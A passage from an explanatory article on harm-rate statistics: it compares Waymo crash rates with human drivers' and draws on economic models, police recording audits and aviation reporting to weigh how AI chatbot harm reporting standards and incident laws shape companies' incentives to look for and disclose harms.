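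Serious crashes are rare, with about three for Waymo against 58 expected, and deaths are much rarer. Slightly more than one person dies for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so human drivers would have about three fatal crashes over Waymo's total distance. A company exactly as dangerous as human drivers would still have about a one in 20 chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance. The evidence that Waymo prevents injuries is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it prevents deaths.

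The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers removed the Waymo crashes that a person wouldn't normally report to the police, rather than raising the human rate to allow for unreported crashes. They examined 1,692 federal records of crashes involving self-driving cars from July 2021 to December 2024, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million driverless miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06.

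The Waymo rate comes from 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, so chance could put it between about 1.0 and 1.6 crashes per million miles, a range that is still far below the human rate. The results for individual cities are less certain. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven relatively little.

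The 35% figure for San Francisco is much lower than Waymo's own 90%. The two figures cover different years and different kinds of crash, and Waymo may be better at avoiding injuries than dents. Some of the gap could also come from Waymo's adjustment for the streets it uses, because human drivers crash unusually often there. The institute's figure is the better choice for a reader who wants a cautious estimate.

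The institute could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other self-driving company's mileage was available. By disclosing its mileage, Waymo became the only company that the study could show to be safer or more dangerous than human drivers. In a separate comment to NHTSA, IIHS asked for standardized mileage reporting and for crash records that match other road-safety data more closely. Without these changes, researchers have to read each crash description to decide whether a human driver would have reported the crash, which will become impractical as fleets grow. NHTSA also warns of duplicates, because several companies may report the same crash and the agency can't always match their reports.

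### What a standard for chatbots would have to fix

Each type of harm, from fraud to bad medical advice, would need its own standard, just as injury crashes and parking scrapes need separate rates. Each standard would have to specify five things. The table uses the uploading of known child abuse images as an example because companies already have a common way to detect it.

| | Driverless cars | Uploads of known abuse images |
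|---|---|---|
| Case definition | A crash in which someone reports an injury | An upload that matches a shared list of confirmed images |
| Unit | One vehicle in one crash | One account in one month, however many reports it leads to |
| Exposure | Miles without a human driver | Images uploaded in the same month |
| Severity | Any injury, airbag deployment, serious injury or death | A scale that every company applies to the same list |
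| Detection method | Car sensors and police records, with a correction for unreported crashes | The list, the matching threshold and the share of uploads scanned |

The case definition would have to specify whether a near match counts, since Amazon's loose matching produced a million false alarms. A common reporting unit would keep a company that files one report per conversation from looking worse than one that combines conversations by account.

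To measure exposure, companies would need to publish their average number of users over the reporting period. Otherwise, a fast-growing service could divide six months of reports by its latest and largest user count. The account and upload counts would also have to cover the same products as the reports. Anthropic says it scans content on its first-party services, so people who reach Claude through another company's app shouldn't be in the denominator for those reports.

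Companies may not want competitors to know how many images their users upload. The carmakers' pooled mileage suggests that a neutral organisation could receive the usage figures and publish only the rates.

Severity is harder to standardize for chatbots than for cars. A crash can be classified by whether an airbag went off, which doesn't depend on the company's judgment, but few chatbot harms have such a clear marker. Even the clinicians who graded ChatGPT's replies to people in distress disagreed about a quarter of the time. A standard could have the same trained graders score cases from every company, without knowing which company each case came from.

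The detection method matters most for the ranking. If two companies scan every upload against the same list with the same threshold, they should detect nearly the same share of known images, and the difference in their rates will mostly reflect what users upload. If one scans only half of its uploads, an analyst can double its count, provided the company chose that half at random. An auditor could check the companies' claims about their scanning by adding the hashes of some harmless test pictures to the list, uploading the pictures to each service and counting how many each one catches.

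This would work well for copies of known images but not for newly made ones, which each company looks for with its own classifier. For those, and for harms such as dangerous advice, a standard would have to require each company to publish its sensitivity and specificity on a common set of test cases. An analyst could then apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to each company's rate, though the correction is unreliable for very rare harms.

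## What happens when high counts are punished

Any standard for chatbots would depend on companies continuing to search for harm. But if regulators, customers or journalists punish the company with the highest count, companies have a reason to search less, because that is the easiest way to lower their counts.

### When it pays to report

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, work out when someone who has caused harm will admit it. Suppose Provider B knows about a harm that the regulator has a one in ten chance of discovering, and the fine for an undisclosed harm is $100,000. Keeping quiet costs B $10,000 on average, so B will report the harm if the fine for a reported one is no higher than that. In general, a company reports when

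fine for a reported harm ≤ chance of discovery × fine for an unreported harm

The lower fine doesn't weaken deterrence, because B's expected fine is $10,000 either way. The regulator saves the cost of investigating companies that confess, and B pays a known amount instead of risking a larger fine.

The discount works only if the regulator keeps checking companies that don't confess. When Kaplow and Shavell extend their model to harms of different severity, the best policy is to examine people most often when they report nothing and never when they report the worst harms, since those who report the worst harms already pay the highest fine. People who read a table of counts tend to do the opposite and question the company with the highest count.

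Bad publicity acts as an extra fine on reporting. If each reported harm costs B $15,000 in lost customers, B will keep quiet even if the regulator waives its fine.

Kaplow and Shavell assume that people know what harm they have done. An AI provider usually has to search for it first.

### When it pays not to look

*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) studies companies that must investigate to learn whether they are breaking the law. Its example is the Coors brewery in Colorado, which discovered through a costly review that spilled beer was giving off illegal emissions. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines, although it would never have known about the emissions without the company's review.

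Ordinary fines discourage such reviews in two ways. An investigation leaves documents and witnesses, so the company is more likely to be fined for any harm it finds and doesn't fix. And a company that hasn't looked is so unlikely to be fined that finding and fixing the problem would save it little money.

Suppose B suspects that its chatbot has a fault that will cause $10 million of harm. Finding the fault would cost $0.5 million, and fixing it another $2 million. The regulator has a 50% chance of learning about the fault if B finds it and leaves it unfixed, and a 5% chance if B never looks. If the regulator learns about the fault, it fines B $20 million unless B has fixed it.

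| B's choice | Expected cost to B | Harm to users |
|---|---|---|
| Find the fault and fix it | $0.5m + $2m = $2.5m | None |
| Find the fault and leave it | $0.5m + 50% × $20m = $10.5m | $10m |
| Don't look | 5% × $20m = $1m | $10m |

B saves $1.5 million by not looking, and its users suffer $10 million of harm.

Forgiving B for whatever it finds would not help. Finding the fault and leaving it would then cost B only $0.5 million, so B would look for the fault but not fix it. Forgiving B only if it fixes the fault would change nothing, because B already pays no fine in that case.

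Pfaff and Sanchirico's basic solution is to raise the fine for companies that didn't look until they, too, expect to pay for the full harm. In this example, the fine would be $200 million, since 5% of $200 million is $10 million. B's cheapest choice would then be to find and fix the fault, though any fine above $50 million would be enough. The solution works only if companies can pay such fines, which a small AI company could not.

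The regulator also has to know who looked. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest using the way a violation came to light as a clue. In their example, the regulator catches 30% of companies that investigated and 15% of those that didn't. It finds a revealing internal document in 70% of the first group's cases but only 20% of the second's. If the fine is four-thirds of the harm when there is a document and eight times the harm when there isn't, both kinds of company expect to pay exactly the harm they caused. (The article gives the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but the sums work only with four-thirds.)

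Another of their proposals, "inverse negligence", adds a penalty for any harm the company would have fixed if it had known. Criminal law usually punishes people more for harm they knew about, but this rule punishes avoidable ignorance. An AI company that never scanned for known abuse images would pay a larger penalty than one that scanned and decided, after weighing the cost, to leave a minor problem alone.

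### Police forces that missed a fifth of crimes

Police in England and Wales worked for decades under pressure to show good results, including national targets for reducing particular crimes, which the government scrapped in 2010. The police inspectorate, HMIC, later examined a national sample of 6,880 reported crimes from all 43 forces to check whether police had recorded them. Its report, *Crime Recording Making the Victim Count* (2014), estimated that police had failed to record 19% of reported crimes, or more than 800,000 a year. The share was 33% for violence and 26% for sexual offences. Inspectors also reviewed 3,246 decisions to cancel a crime record and judged 664 of them wrong, including more than 200 that concerned rape.

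It is less clear how much of this the targets caused. A parliamentary committee had concluded that numerical targets create "perverse incentives to mis-record crime", according to UK Parliament's *Why we can’t rely on police recorded crime statistics* (2014). HMIC looked for hard evidence of dishonest manipulation but found relatively little, and mainly blamed poor supervision and officers who didn't know the rules. It also found that police had put 96% of recorded crimes in the right category, so they probably weren't routinely relabelling serious crimes as minor ones. But several forces admitted that pressure to perform had distorted their recording in the past. Targets can also do damage without dishonesty, because a police chief whose figures look good has little reason to find out whether officers know the rules.

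The UK Statistics Authority withdrew the figures' accreditation in January 2014, ten months before the inspection report. The figures are still official statistics, but the Office for National Statistics' *Crime in England and Wales QMI* (2026) confirms that only those for homicide have regained accreditation.

After 2014, police forces had a new worry because inspectors kept returning to look for unrecorded crimes. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (2024) reports that police were recording 80.5% of reported crimes in 2014 and 92.4% by the 2021–22 inspections. If the public had reported the same number of crimes throughout, that change would have raised the official count by about 15%.

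Police and inspectors told the regulator that some forces had overcorrected, recording doubtful incidents as crimes because they feared a bad inspection. The inspectorate estimated that several forces were over-recording in some way. This is better evidence than the 2014 inspection that pressure changes the figures, because recording moved in the direction inspectors rewarded. Reported sexual assaults at US colleges had likewise risen during government audits.

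### Pilots who report their own mistakes

Aviation regulators have tried protecting people who report. According to the official chronology quoted in *FAA History Lesson* (2007), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) promised in 1968 not to punish pilots who reported near mid-air collisions, then ended the policy at the end of 1971. It started a broader reporting programme in 1975, a few months after an airliner crash in Virginia killed 92 people.

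*The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) explains that pilots' organisations initially refused to take part because they believed the FAA had manipulated or left out data from an earlier study of near collisions. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power to discipline pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA removed the names, and the FAA waived punishment for everyone involved in an incident if somebody reported it within five days.

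The immunity had limits. NASA passed reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. The FAA could still punish recklessness, gross negligence and deliberate misconduct if it had evidence from another source.

The aviation organisations also insisted on removing airline names and aircraft makes and models from the database. That may have encouraged frankness, but it meant that nobody could use the reports to compare airlines. An AI reporting scheme would face the same choice. If it published totals for each company, companies would have a reason to discourage their staff from reporting.

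The number of reports has grown from about 3,000 a year to 32,000, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*. The increase shows that people are willing to use the system, but it doesn't show that flying is safer. Individual reports are more persuasive evidence of safety benefits. Eisenbraun describes a major airport that resurfaced a runway after one report warned that it was dangerously slippery when wet. When a 1979 evaluation asked whether the system had improved safety, pilots' groups mostly said yes and the FAA mostly said no. Both had an interest in the answer, since the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, was trying to abolish the immunity because he thought it got in the way of enforcement. After protests, Bond settled for a compromise.

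The FAA undercounted near collisions while using the count to defend its record. Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, recounts that after the government fired three quarters of its air traffic controllers over a strike in 1981, the FAA repeatedly cited a falling number of near-collision reports as a sign that flying was still safe. A consumer group then obtained the original field reports and found that many had never reached the national database. Near collisions had in fact been rising since the strike, and the FAA revised its figures from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984.

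Poor procedure could explain the missing reports, since staff entered reports only after investigating them and never investigated some. Still, the FAA had cited the falling figures for years before an outside group checked them. The corrected figures weren't a good measure of danger either. In 1985, pilots and crew reported 758 near collisions, but the 24 actual midair collisions were the second-lowest total in 20 years.

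### When silence is the bigger risk

Penalties for failing to report can produce too many reports, as happened with some police forces and may have happened with Amazon's million false alarms. Suppose a provider that fails to report a real abuse image has a one in ten chance of a $100,000 fine. If one flagged picture in 250 is real, leaving a flagged picture unreported costs the provider $40 on average:

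(1 ÷ 250) × (1 ÷ 10) × $100,000 = $40

An automatic report costs almost nothing, while paying someone to look at the picture first might cost $1. The provider's cheapest policy is therefore to report every flagged picture without checking it, which leaves the hotline to sort through them.

A small charge for false reports, such as $2 each, would change this by making it cheaper for the provider to check first. The provider would still report any picture that remained doubtful after the check, because even with a one in 1,000 chance that the picture was real, not reporting it would cost $10 on average. A much larger charge could lead providers to hold back reports of pictures that might be real.

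### What AI incident laws reward

Three laws require some AI companies to report serious incidents to the authorities: the EU's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027. Mengesha and colleagues, who summarise these laws, knew of no other jurisdiction with such a requirement in May 2026.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
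|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, and providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | A handful of developers of the most advanced models |
| What they report | "Serious incidents" | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model |
| Publication | No duty on the authorities to combine or publish reports | No public disclosure requirement |

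All three laws leave out many of the harms that hotlines and news databases count. Mengesha and colleagues argue that even the EU's definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would call serious. If Provider A's 1,000 harms were mostly small frauds and bad advice, few or none would qualify, so these laws would give A no extra reason to look for them.

Keeping incident reports out of public view removes one reason for companies to stay quiet, because reporting an incident doesn't automatically lead to a bad headline. It also means the laws won't give outsiders the data to compare companies. Under the EU rules, reporting an incident still triggers an investigation, which a company avoids if it never notices the incident.

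The EU partly deals with this by requiring companies to look. Article 72 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after release, and a code of practice sets similar expectations for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The US hotline law, by contrast, requires no searching. But neither EU text specifies a method of analysis, so A and B could both monitor their products and still find very different shares of the harm.

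A regulator that received ten reports from A and none from B would therefore need to ask how each company had searched. If it had time to inspect only one, Kaplow and Shavell's result suggests choosing B.

### Protecting reporters without excusing negligence

Protecting companies that report harm can also shelter companies that cause it carelessly. People have argued about this in US environmental law for decades. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) describes how several states began to keep companies' internal environmental audits out of court, while others proposed immunity for companies that reported and corrected violations. Environmental groups replied that many of these protections let polluters escape punishment, according to *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*.

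The groups have a good case against unconditional immunity, which in the worked example led B to find the fault and leave it unfixed. The federal Environmental Protection Agency attached more conditions to its 1995 policy. It waived the part of a fine that reflects the seriousness of a violation if the company had found the violation through a systematic audit, disclosed it within 10 days and corrected it within 60. Repeated violations and those that could cause serious harm didn't qualify. A company that met the other conditions without a systematic audit still got a 75% reduction in that part of the fine, so the extra reward for looking systematically was fairly small.

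A regulator could instead set a minimum level of detection, such as requiring every chatbot company that accepts pictures to compare them with a shared list of known abuse images. B would then break the rules by not looking, and the regulator could act without first finding a victim. For harms without an established detection method, a fixed minimum could become outdated quickly, or companies could treat it as the most they need to do.

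The minimum also needs an audit. Inspectors could copy the police inspection by drawing a random sample of complaints from users and checking how many the company had logged as harms. That would reveal complaints that staff had ignored. Finding harms that nobody had complained about would require a sample of conversations.

Finally, the penalty for hiding a harm should be much larger than the penalty for disclosing one. Pfaff and Sanchirico show that two levels of fine can be enough, even if the regulator can't tell who looked. In B's case, the fine would be $10 million for a fault that B disclosed and $200 million for one the regulator found on its own.

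| B's choice | Expected cost to B |
|---|---|
| Find the fault and fix it | $2.5m |
| Find it, disclose it and leave it | $0.5m + $10m = $10.5m |
| Find it, hide it and leave it | $0.5m + 50% × $200m = $100.5m |
| Don't look | 5% × $200m = $10m |

B now does best by finding the fault and fixing it, and hiding it is by far the worst choice. But the scheme relies on honest disclosures. Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that a company might confess to minor violations hoping the regulator will stop looking for serious ones, so a long list of small, voluntary disclosures shouldn't exempt a company from inspection.
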